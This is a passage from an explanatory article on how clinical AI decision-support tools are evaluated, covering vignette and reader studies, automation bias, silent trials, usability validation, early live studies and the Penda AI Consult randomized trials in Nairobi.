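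Physicians averaged 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second. The 3.0-point difference (interval −1.7 to 7.6) could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which most affect what happens to a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (interval 1.1 to 16). Both groups beat the 75 percent that physicians scored with normal resources, but neither beat the AI alone, which averaged 87 percent according to the paper's results and 90 percent according to its abstract.

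The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75 percent is the second group's score on their first answers, so their gain of 6.8 points includes whatever they would have gained from looking at the case again. The comparison between the AI-first group and those first answers doesn't have this problem, and it showed a larger gain of about 10 points. The new design may have helped with the problem in Goh's trial, but Everett's participants were also more used to such models, and the researchers had shown them how to paste the entire case into the AI. Pasting in the entire case could alone explain much of the improvement if Goh's participants had typed in only parts of it.

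Asking the physician to go first had an unexpected drawback. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyze the case before considering the physician's answers, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them and 3 percent when it hadn't. An AI that is influenced by the physician's diagnoses is less likely to catch the physician's mistakes. The AI's reply still helped more often than it hurt, since scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

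All of this evidence comes from only a few cases. Across the two trials by Goh's team and the one by Everett's, about 200 physicians worked on eleven different vignettes. In their analysis, Everett and colleagues also treated their six vignettes as fixed rather than as a sample, so their intervals don't include uncertainty about how physicians would do on other patients.

In *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues examined the same question in four studies using medical images and recordings. Two of the studies compared seeing the AI's advice first with answering first. In one, fourteen radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans, using each order for half of the scans. In the other, forty-four medical professionals and students read electrocardiograms (ECGs), and each was randomly assigned to one order. In the remaining two studies, everyone answered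 first.

| Accuracy | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 44 | 16 | 256 |
| Cases | 240 | 20 | 18 | Up to 90 |
| People alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI first | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Person first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second person settles disagreements (simulated) | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

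Seeing the AI first gave better results in both direct comparisons, the same direction as in Everett's trial. If this holds up, many online experiments have underestimated what AI advice can do, because they nearly always have people answer first. The ECG result is a little hard to believe. People who saw the AI first scored 12 points higher than the AI, so they must have caught a large share of its errors, yet colleagues in the other group scored only 54 percent unaided. The AI-first group may have been better at reading ECGs to begin with, but nobody can check because they never gave an unaided answer. In the MRI study, the two orders used different scans, so one set may have been easier.

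The last row of the table describes an arrangement that the researchers call *displacement*. The first clinician never sees the AI's opinion. If she and the AI agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second clinician decides, also without seeing the AI. For yes-or-no questions, if *H* is the chance that a clinician is right, *A* is the chance that the AI is right, and their errors are independent, then:

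accuracy = *H* × *A* + (1 − *H*) × *A* × *H* + *H* × (1 − *A*) × *H*

The first term covers cases where the clinician and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where one of them is wrong and the second clinician sides with whichever is right. For the MRI scans this gives 0.608 + 0.146 + 0.116, or 87 percent. The arrangement did worse on ECGs because a second clinician who is right 54 percent of the time is barely better than chance. On the MRI scans, the clinician and the AI disagreed 32 percent of the time, so a hospital would need about a third more readings.

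Nobody in these studies worked this way. The researchers simulated displacement by drawing pairs of answers participants had already given on their own. A real tiebreaker would see only disputed scans, would soon realize this, and might read them differently. The margins of error, mostly a point or less, are also too small. For displacement, Cabitza and colleagues calculated them from the number of simulated runs, which they could have made as large as they liked. For the AI alone, they used the total number of human judgments. But there were only 18 spine X-rays, and a score of 78 percent on 18 cases has a margin of about 19 points as an estimate of how the AI would do on other cases.

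### Planting errors, and simulation

Before buying an AI tool, a hospital would like to know what its staff will do when the tool is wrong. Researchers can't deliberately give doctors bad advice about real patients, so in live work they would have to wait for the AI to make mistakes, and often they wouldn't learn which advice was wrong until much later, if at all. *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, by Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, gives these problems as the main reason to use prepared cases. Researchers know the right answers to these cases and can plant errors where they want them without putting patients at risk.

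In an elaborate simulation, a team might carry out an emergency blood transfusion on a mannequin, with working monitors, colleagues to talk to and an AI that gives advice during the procedure. This recreates some of the interruptions and time pressure that a vignette leaves out, but each case is slow and expensive to run, so a study will have few of them. Lyell and colleagues advise researchers to reproduce only what the decision depends on. Someone reading an X-ray, for example, needs to know why the patient came in and have software that can zoom and adjust the contrast.

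Thirty-four medical students each diagnosed nine patients from a short description and a chest X-ray. The researchers wrote the "AI" findings themselves, a method known as *Wizard of Oz*. The findings were correct for three patients, plausible but wrong for three, and missing for three. Students were right 60 percent of the time without findings, 81 percent with correct findings and 49 percent with wrong ones, even though the researchers had warned them to double-check the findings.

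The 11-point loss is automation bias, which the researchers could measure because the study included a condition without advice. By these figures, such an AI would raise average accuracy if it was right more than about a third of the time (11 divided by 32) and students kept responding in the same way. So automation bias doesn't by itself make a tool harmful, but a hospital would still want to know whether the new errors were worse than the ones the tool prevented.

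Experience offers some protection against following wrong AI suggestions, though less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a grade for each. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

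| Radiologists | Correct grade when the AI was right | Correct grade when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the AI's advice was correct, so a study that planted no errors would have suggested that experience hardly matters. When the advice was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time, though there were only five of them. Unlike Lyell's experiment, this one can't separate errors that the AI caused from errors that the radiologists would have made anyway, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. The scale also has several grades, and some of the mistakes would not have changed what happened to the woman.

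### What prepared cases distort

Professionals notice the difference between a prepared case and their own work. In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025), ten dental specialists diagnosed mouth lesions from photographs with the help of an AI. They objected that they would normally see the patient and ask about braces, smoking and age. They also expected to consult an AI only for difficult cases, whereas the experiment gave them advice on one case after another. Constant advice may encourage people to stop checking it, so a study like this could find more over-reliance than a clinic would. Turchi and colleagues recommend giving clinicians the patient's background even when the AI can't use it. That would also give clinicians a chance to notice when the AI has missed something.

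A less visible distortion arises because the disease is more common in the prepared cases than in practice. In a breast-screening program, perhaps 6 women in 1,000 have cancer. At that rate, researchers would need nearly 17,000 mammograms to include 100 cancers, and a radiologist who spent a minute on each would need about 280 hours to read them once. Researchers therefore *enrich* the set, often until a large share of the cases have the disease. The table shows how this affects the results of an AI with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity.

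| Per 10,000 cases | Half have the disease | 0.6 percent have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 4,500 | 54 |
| People without the disease | 5,000 | 9,940 |
| Of these, flagged | 500 | 994 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 5% |

The AI is the same in both columns, but a flag is much less likely to indicate cancer in the screening program. In the enriched set, a radiologist who accepts every flag will be right nine times out of ten. If she did the same in the screening program, she would call back about 18 healthy women for each one with cancer. In the clinic, she must dismiss most flags while still acting on the few that indicate cancer, and the enriched set gives her hardly any practice at this. A study could therefore find that she uses the AI's flags very well in the laboratory but reveal little about how she would handle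 flags in her own clinic.

Researchers can calculate what share of flags would be right at the clinic's prevalence, because sensitivity and specificity by definition don't depend on prevalence. They can't adjust for the radiologist's behavior the same way. A radiologist who finds disease in every second case will probably start to expect it, look harder and call more images abnormal, so her own sensitivity and specificity may differ from those in the clinic.

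Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, tested whether radiologists read mammograms differently in a study than in the clinic. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had first read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them, in a set with many more cancers than usual. In the clinic, they did significantly better on average and differed less from one another than in the laboratory. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers determined who had cancer, because a woman whom a radiologist had called back was more likely to have the tests that confirmed it. But the result fits the simpler explanation that people take more care, or at least apply more consistent standards, when a patient is waiting for the answer.

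None of these radiologists used AI, so the study can't show how the laboratory changes its benefit. But if specialists miss more cancers in the laboratory than at work, AI has more mistakes to fix in the laboratory, and a laboratory study of AI will tend to exaggerate its value. The wider spread between readers can also increase the uncertainty that only more radiologists can reduce.

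## Silent running and small studies in live work

A tool that does well on prepared cases may fail on live data or when busy staff use it. A large trial is an expensive way to find this out, and it could harm patients through a fault that a few weeks of checking would have caught. To look for such faults before a large trial, developers can run the AI silently on live cases, then have representative users try it in a realistic simulation, and then let a few clinicians use it with real patients.

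### Silent running

In *silent running*, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the AI processes live cases but the people making decisions never see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how this exposed a serious fault in a model at a Toronto children's hospital. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney and predicts which kidneys are obstructed, meaning the child will eventually need surgery. The swelling often goes away by itself, so good predictions could spare some children invasive tests.

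The model had an AUC of 0.90 on images held back from the original data. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients while the clinicians treated them as usual. The AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney at its chosen threshold.

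The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than the original ones and more often had the obstruction on the right. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which was JPEG for the original images and PNG for the new ones. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of data and tested it silently on a second group of patients, where the AUC was 0.91. The second group was necessary because the team had used the first to find the fix.

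Clinicians would have had difficulty using even the repaired model, because only about one in five of its flags was right. It caught 97 percent of obstructed kidneys in the second group but also flagged 46 percent of the others, and only 75 of the 711 scans showed an obstructed kidney. Silent running can measure how often flags are right, how many flags clinicians would get each day, and whether the flags would arrive in time. It can't show whether surgeons who saw them would operate on children who didn't need surgery.

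Hiding the output also keeps the predictions from biasing the measure of accuracy. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child later had surgery. If surgeons could see the predictions, they might decide to operate because of a high score, and the operation would then count as evidence that the model had been right.

Silent data can still be too sparse to answer some questions. Kwong and colleagues found that the model's sensitivity was above 90 percent in all the subgroups they checked. For girls it was 100 percent, but the second group included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. Detecting all six is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 54 percent.

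Silent running is fairly easy to get approved because it doesn't change anyone's care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that British hospital managers allowed a shadow-mode test as a routine service evaluation. The team used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. But there are no agreed rules for running such a test. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in methods and measures. According to the eye-care magazine mivision, the CANAIRI project is writing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

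Silent running seems reasonable for tools that read data the hospital collects anyway, such as scans and blood tests. It would make less sense for a chatbot, which has nothing to process until somebody talks to it.

### Usability validation

A *usability validation* test checks whether the intended users can operate a finished product without serious mistakes. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) focuses the test on *critical tasks*, tasks that could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all. For a clinical alert, these might include noticing the warning, matching it to the right patient and rejecting it when it is wrong.

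FDA expects participants to represent the intended users and to perform every critical task with the final interface. Conditions should be realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use, with distractions or dim lighting if those could matter. Participants should get the same training as real users, and some time should pass between training and the test because people forget what they have learned. The manufacturer's employees shouldn't take part, except in rare cases. FDA accepts thinking aloud in earlier testing but not in validation, because people don't normally work that way.

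Observers record errors and *close calls*, in which a user makes a mistake but corrects it before it causes harm. They then interview each participant about what went wrong. The goal is to find the cause of each problem rather than to estimate an error rate. FDA prefers that manufacturers fix problems by changing the design, since users may forget their training or never read a warning. A manufacturer that relies on new instructions or more training instead has to provide data showing that they work.

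FDA's general minimum is 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a tool for both nurses and doctors would usually need at least 30. The number comes largely from a 2003 study in which 60 people used one piece of software. Samples of 15 found an average of 97 percent of the known problems and never less than 90 percent, while some samples of five found only 55 percent. FDA acknowledges that the right number for another product is hard to calculate. With 15 participants, the chance that at least one will run into a problem is 79 percent if it affects one user in ten, but only 14 percent if it affects one in a hundred.

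A short simulation can also miss problems that develop gradually. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a device has given so many false alarms that a user ignores a correct warning that it is overheating. A participant who first saw the device an hour ago has had little time to stop trusting it. FDA recommends testing in actual use when simulation isn't adequate, but cautions that people in clinical studies usually get closer supervision and different training than ordinary users do.

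FDA revised this guidance in August 2026. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a consultancy's account, reports that the revision mostly updated terminology and left the core expectations unchanged. A companion document from May covers which results manufacturers should submit. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that manufacturers may not need to submit validation data for a new device with critical tasks if its interface is simple, has a good history of use or already has adequate safeguards. Lenz advises companies to have the data ready anyway, because FDA's reviewers tend to ask for it.

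### What early live studies should report

Once clinicians start using a tool with real patients, researchers can see what they do with it during ordinary work. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that an international group of experts produced in 2022, covers the reporting of these early studies. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Among other things, researchers should report:

- who the users were, how the researchers recruited them and what training they received;
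- which version of the AI they used, what data it took in, and what happened when data were missing or poor;
- where the AI fitted into the workflow, and who made the final decision;
- how often people used it, and whether they used it as intended;
- when users departed from its advice, and why;
- errors, malfunctions and harms, with their frequency and apparent causes;
- how usable it was, and how users' performance changed with experience;
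- any changes to the AI during the study, with the reasons and the results.

Early studies are partly meant to improve the AI, although changing it during a large trial complicates the trial. A comparison group is optional because early studies are usually too small to measure benefit. The experts considered users' trust in the AI important but left it out because they knew of no accepted way to measure it.

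DECIDE-AI sets standards for how to report studies, not how to conduct them, so following it doesn't prove that a study was good. For example, a team that never examined how performance changed with experience can satisfy the item on this by saying so and explaining why.

### Eye screening in Thailand

A study that predates DECIDE-AI shows why the guideline's questions about data and workflow matter. Google had developed an AI that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed nurses using the AI at 11 clinics in Thailand and interviewed them about their work. The team visited regularly over eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

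The system sensibly rejected photographs below its quality standard, but the clinics often couldn't produce ones that met it. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that poor lighting led to unusable images and frustrated users. Slow internet connections delayed screening, and some patients had to come back another day. Staff also worried about the time, cost and travel the new process might require of patients. Silent running could have revealed the poor images and slow connections, but the burden on patients becomes visible only when the AI's output affects their care.

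Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later study at several Thai sites, which found that such a system could match retina specialists during live screening. But the system rejected between 8 and 39 percent of images. Suppose an AI detects 90 percent of the disease in the images it accepts, and disease is equally common in the images it rejects. It then detects 83 percent of all disease if it rejects 8 percent of images, but only 55 percent if it rejects 39 percent. The clinic can make up the difference only if patients whose images were rejected get a new photograph or an examination by a specialist.

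A developer could relax the image-quality standard so that more patients got a result, but more of those results would probably be wrong. The better choice depends on what a clinic can do for patients whose images fail. A clinic with a specialist on site can use a stricter standard than a clinic whose patients would have to travel for a day to see one.

### Four weeks in an emergency department

The Thai nurses had trouble getting results from their AI, whereas physicians in a more recent study got good results but gradually stopped looking at them. Shaked, a system developed at Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel, uses several language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments for emergency patients. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a four-week *Nature Medicine* study of 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had Shaked. Expert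 reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But the share of physicians using the system fell from 68 to 30 percent during the study.

The odds that a physician would open the software also fell within shifts, by 28 percent with each additional hour (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 38). If this pattern held throughout a shift, a physician with a 50 percent chance of opening the software at the start would have a 21 percent chance after four hours and a 7 percent chance after eight.

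Yesil blames fatigue, but these figures don't establish that. Tiredness late in a shift wouldn't by itself explain a decline over four weeks, unless physicians were also getting more tired each week. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have decided that the advice, even when clinically appropriate, was seldom useful because they had already thought of it. Late in a shift, physicians may also have a fuller waiting room or patients to hand over.

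Another possible reason is that physicians are reluctant to see themselves as the kind of clinician who would benefit from diagnostic support, as emergency physicians were in an earlier interview study, *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*.

Lower use isn't necessarily a failure, because physicians may have been learning where Shaked helped. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Researchers could check this by running the software silently whenever a physician didn't open it. If the hidden advice matched what the physician did anyway, the physician lost nothing by skipping it, but the low use would be a more serious problem if the advice often contained something important that the physician had missed.

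### What two parallel units can show

Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units (p = 0.99). Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with Shaked, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.077). A few months earlier, Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026) reported the developers' claims that Shaked had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for consultations by 25 minutes. These may be different measures from the ones in the study, but the article mentions no comparison group, so the improvement could be due to a quieter season or extra staff.

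Comparing two units over the same weeks controls for the season but not for lasting differences between the units. One may have more experienced staff, sicker patients or faster access to a scanner. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a trial registration that appears to cover this study and describes the design as observational, so there is no reason to assume that random assignment made the two groups similar.

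The equal lengths of stay could therefore hide either a benefit or a harm. Suppose patients had stayed 5.3 hours in the unit that later got the AI and 4.9 hours in the other before the study. Equal stays during the study would then suggest that the AI had shortened stays by 0.4 hours. If stays had instead been shorter in the first unit, the same result would suggest that the AI had lengthened them. Measuring stays in both units beforehand would help, although something else could still change in one of the units during the study.

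Adding patients doesn't solve this problem, because there is still only one unit with the AI and one without it. A hospital with two units could instead choose at random each week which one has the AI. Each unit would then serve as its own comparison, but physicians might carry over habits from the weeks with the AI. In the existing design, physicians who work in both units could also carry habits from the AI unit to the other, which would make the units look more alike.

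Because of chance variation, the study could also easily have missed a saving of 15 minutes per patient, which would matter a good deal to a crowded department. If the two units had equal numbers of patients and individual stays had a standard deviation of four hours, the margin of error on the difference in average stay would be about 28 minutes.

### What to settle before a large trial

Before a large trial starts, the team should know that the AI works on the site's live data, that representative users can perform the critical tasks, and that there is a workable procedure for cases the AI can't handle. It should also have chosen the AI version and alert threshold for the trial. If an early study leads to a major redesign, as happened with AI Consult in Nairobi after low uptake, the team needs to check the new version before testing it on thousands of patients.

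Use should have leveled off too, or the team should at least know how fast it is falling. If a tool helps only the patients whose clinicians open it, a fall in use from 68 to 30 percent cuts the average benefit by more than half. A trial would then need about five times as many patients to detect the smaller benefit. A team that planned its trial around first-week use would probably detect no benefit, even if the tool worked well for the clinicians who still used it.

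A small early study can show how a tool is used, how much data goes missing and how much outcomes vary, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the benefit. Suppose an alert reduces serious treatment errors from 10 to 8 percent of patients. A trial would need about 3,200 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. With 150 per group, the margin of error would be about 6.5 percentage points, so the alert could easily appear harmful or several times as helpful as it really is. If developers run a large trial only when the small study looks promising, they will tend to plan it around an overestimate of the benefit and enroll too few patients.

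Small studies are even weaker evidence about rare harms. The table shows the chance that a harm will occur at least once in studies of different sizes.

| Patients whose care the AI could affect | Harm to 1 patient in 100 | Harm to 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | 95% |

Researchers also have to recognize the harm when it occurs. Some emergency patients get worse whatever anyone does, so a death caused by the AI's advice may not stand out unless a reviewer traces the cause.

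Shaked's record of no adverse events is reassuring about common, obvious harms. But if half of the 1,138 patients were in the unit with the AI, and physicians used it for about half of those, it could have affected the care of only about 280 people. Finding no harm in 280 people is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 percent. In a department that used the system for 50,000 patients a year, a 1 percent rate would mean 500 people harmed annually.

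## Randomized trials in clinics

AI Consult, the language-model alert in Nairobi, is an unusually useful case among tools that have reached a large trial because one network of clinics tested nearly the same version of it in two ways within six months. In the first study, clinicians with the alert made fewer errors, as judged from their notes. In the second, researchers followed patients for two weeks and couldn't show that the alert improved their outcomes.

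### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for about three years and often have no senior colleague to consult. In the first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button in the electronic record to get advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

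The second version, from January 2025, doesn't wait for a request. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the record each time the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, and moves on. The result appears as a traffic light:

- *Green* means no concerns, and the clinician sees a checkmark.
- *Yellow* means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which she can open or ignore.
- *Red* means a safety-critical concern. A pop-up appears, and she has to acknowledge it before continuing, though she can leave her decision as it was.

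Much of the redesign concerned timing. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early prompts also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so the team relaxed that threshold. After launch, staff watching clinicians at work found that alerts were arriving late because the system was handling so many requests at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

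NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a best-case example of the alert. A clinical officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

### The 2025 study of errors

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda and at OpenAI (the study's funder), compared 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their breakdown add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the alert. The main analysis starts on March 1, to give clinicians a month to get used to the new version.

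| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22 to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1 to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7 to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7 to 18% | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35 percent of visits without AI and a treatment error in about 57 percent. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, warns that these high baseline rates and a non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit. Agreement between pairs of physicians on whether a visit contained an error was also low, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement wouldn't create a difference between the groups, but it raises doubts about what counted as an error.

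A bigger difficulty is that Penda both turned on the alerts and pushed clinicians to act on them. In the main period, it coached clinicians in the AI group, appointed colleagues to promote the tool, and told each clinician how often she left red alerts unresolved and how she ranked against her peers. The coaching also addressed clinicians' habit of writing up visits after the patient had gone for medicine, when the alerts came too late to use. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent in the AI group and stayed near 40 percent in the other group, where the software ran but clinicians did not see its alerts.

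The study therefore measured the combined effect of the alert and a coaching program. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4.3 percent lower with AI (interval −3.0 to 11.1). The software was also slower that month, so the later improvement can't be credited to coaching alone. A hospital that installs a similar alert without the coaching may not see a 13 percent reduction.

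Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt. On follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better (p = 0.23). Only about 39 percent of patients answered.

Staff also filed 12 safety reports. Penda's reviewers concluded that the AI's advice hadn't caused harm in any of them, but in one case from each group, the patient died after the model had raised red alerts. In the group without AI, the alerts were hidden from clinicians. In the AI group, the patient was an infant with low oxygen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the advice to give oxygen, because red alerts didn't appear reliably in the first weeks.

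### The 2026 trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial designed around patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with the alert (52) or without it (51). This is *cluster randomization*, because all of one clinician's patients go into the same group. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025, and added no incentives for using the alert.

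The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know each patient's group phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
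|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic decision for fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of hypertension | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

The panel rated 2,000 notes. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note, and all three differences were statistically significant.

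The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel considered 716 of the responses unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice outright only 232 times, so they had followed it at least partly in at least 484 of the unjustified responses.

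### Why adjustment reverses the result

A slightly larger share of patients had a treatment failure with AI, yet the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favors AI. Both can be true because the two groups saw different proportions of their patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with AI saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Penda had split clinicians evenly within each clinic for the 2025 study, but the trial's randomization evidently didn't balance the groups within clinics.

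An invented example with two clinics shows how such an imbalance can reverse a result:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The AI reduces the failure rate by a fifth at each clinic but appears to increase it by a third overall, because most of the patients it was used for were at the clinic with the higher failure rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic, by comparing patients only with others at the same clinic, removes the distortion.

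Adjusting for the clinician, by contrast, accounts for the fact that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. It can also change the estimate by giving less weight to clinicians who saw unusually many patients. It cannot compare a clinician's patients with and without AI, because each clinician was in only one group.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and it was the trial's main analysis. But it is based on only 196 failures across 103 clinicians, an average of fewer than two each. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored AI, but this is weaker support than it seems because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average across clinics.

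NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that wasn't statistically significant because failures were rare. The figure comes from subtracting the odds ratio, 0.77, from 1. Readers will naturally take it to mean that fewer patients had a failure with AI, when 102 did with AI and 94 without. The wording also implies that the decrease was real and only needed a larger sample to confirm it, but the interval runs from 45 percent lower odds to 8 percent higher. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw rates, so readers could conclude that patients did slightly worse with AI. A fair report would give both results and explain that the trial couldn't distinguish a modest benefit from no effect.

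### Contamination

If the researchers had randomized patients instead, each clinician would have seen some patients with the alert and some without. A clinician reminded to count one child's breaths may then count the next child's too, even without the alert. The 2025 study suggests that clinicians do learn this way. In the AI group, the share of visits where the model's first check came up red fell from 45 to 35 percent, which means clinicians were avoiding some problems before any alert appeared. With randomized patients, the control group would have shared that benefit.

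Randomizing clinicians reduces such contamination but doesn't eliminate it, because colleagues talk to each other. One clinician told Penda that better notes among users had a "ripple effect" on non-users. The silent data from the 2025 study are more reassuring, since the share of visits that started red stayed at 45 to 50 percent in the group without AI. In the trial, a configuration error also temporarily gave some control clinicians access to the alert, and the researchers recorded 45 resulting violations.

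The timing of the two studies may have caused more contamination than either of these. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same network and with about the same number of clinicians, so many of them were probably the same people. If the trial's team assigned clinicians to groups without regard to their earlier group, about half of the returning clinicians in its control group had just spent up to 11 weeks with the alert. Any good habits they kept would have narrowed the gap between the groups. Agweyu and colleagues discuss clinicians sharing ideas as a limitation, but not this carryover.

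This contamination would usually make a benefit harder to detect. For example, suppose the alert reduces failures from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, but control patients get a fifth of the benefit through their clinicians' habits. The measured difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 percentage points, and a trial needs over 50 percent more patients to detect it. Contamination can't have been complete, though, because the notes differed so clearly.

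### Excluded visits and blinded raters

The main analysis included 9,347 of the 10,591 eligible patients who agreed to take part. The largest group of excluded patients, 570, had seen clinicians who hadn't consented to join the trial, which is a fairly harmless reason for exclusion. The researchers also excluded 306 patients treated by clinicians from both groups and 254 who saw several clinicians from the same group.

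These last two exclusions depend on what happened during the visit, so they could undo some of the randomization. If a red alert prompts a clinician to call in a colleague about a difficult case, the AI group loses some of its hardest patients and looks better than it should. The 254 patients were split almost evenly between the groups, which is reassuring, but the reason for excluding them is hard to follow. Agweyu and colleagues cite possible confusion about who was exposed to the AI, yet each of these patients saw clinicians from only one group. Analyzing patients by the first clinician they saw could have kept both sets in the trial.

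The patients the researchers couldn't reach, 61 in the AI group and 29 in the control group, are a smaller concern. If one in five had a treatment failure, the AI group would gain about 12 failures and the control group about 6. That gap wouldn't change the conclusion, but it is nearly as large as the raw difference between the groups.

The physicians who rated the notes didn't know which group each came from, according to the University of Birmingham, but they may have been able to guess. The software let clinicians copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record. By the end of the 2025 study, notes were about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without it. The trial's panel also reviewed the text of red alerts, so its members could have learned the model's style. Researchers can test for this by asking raters to guess each note's group and checking whether they do better than chance.

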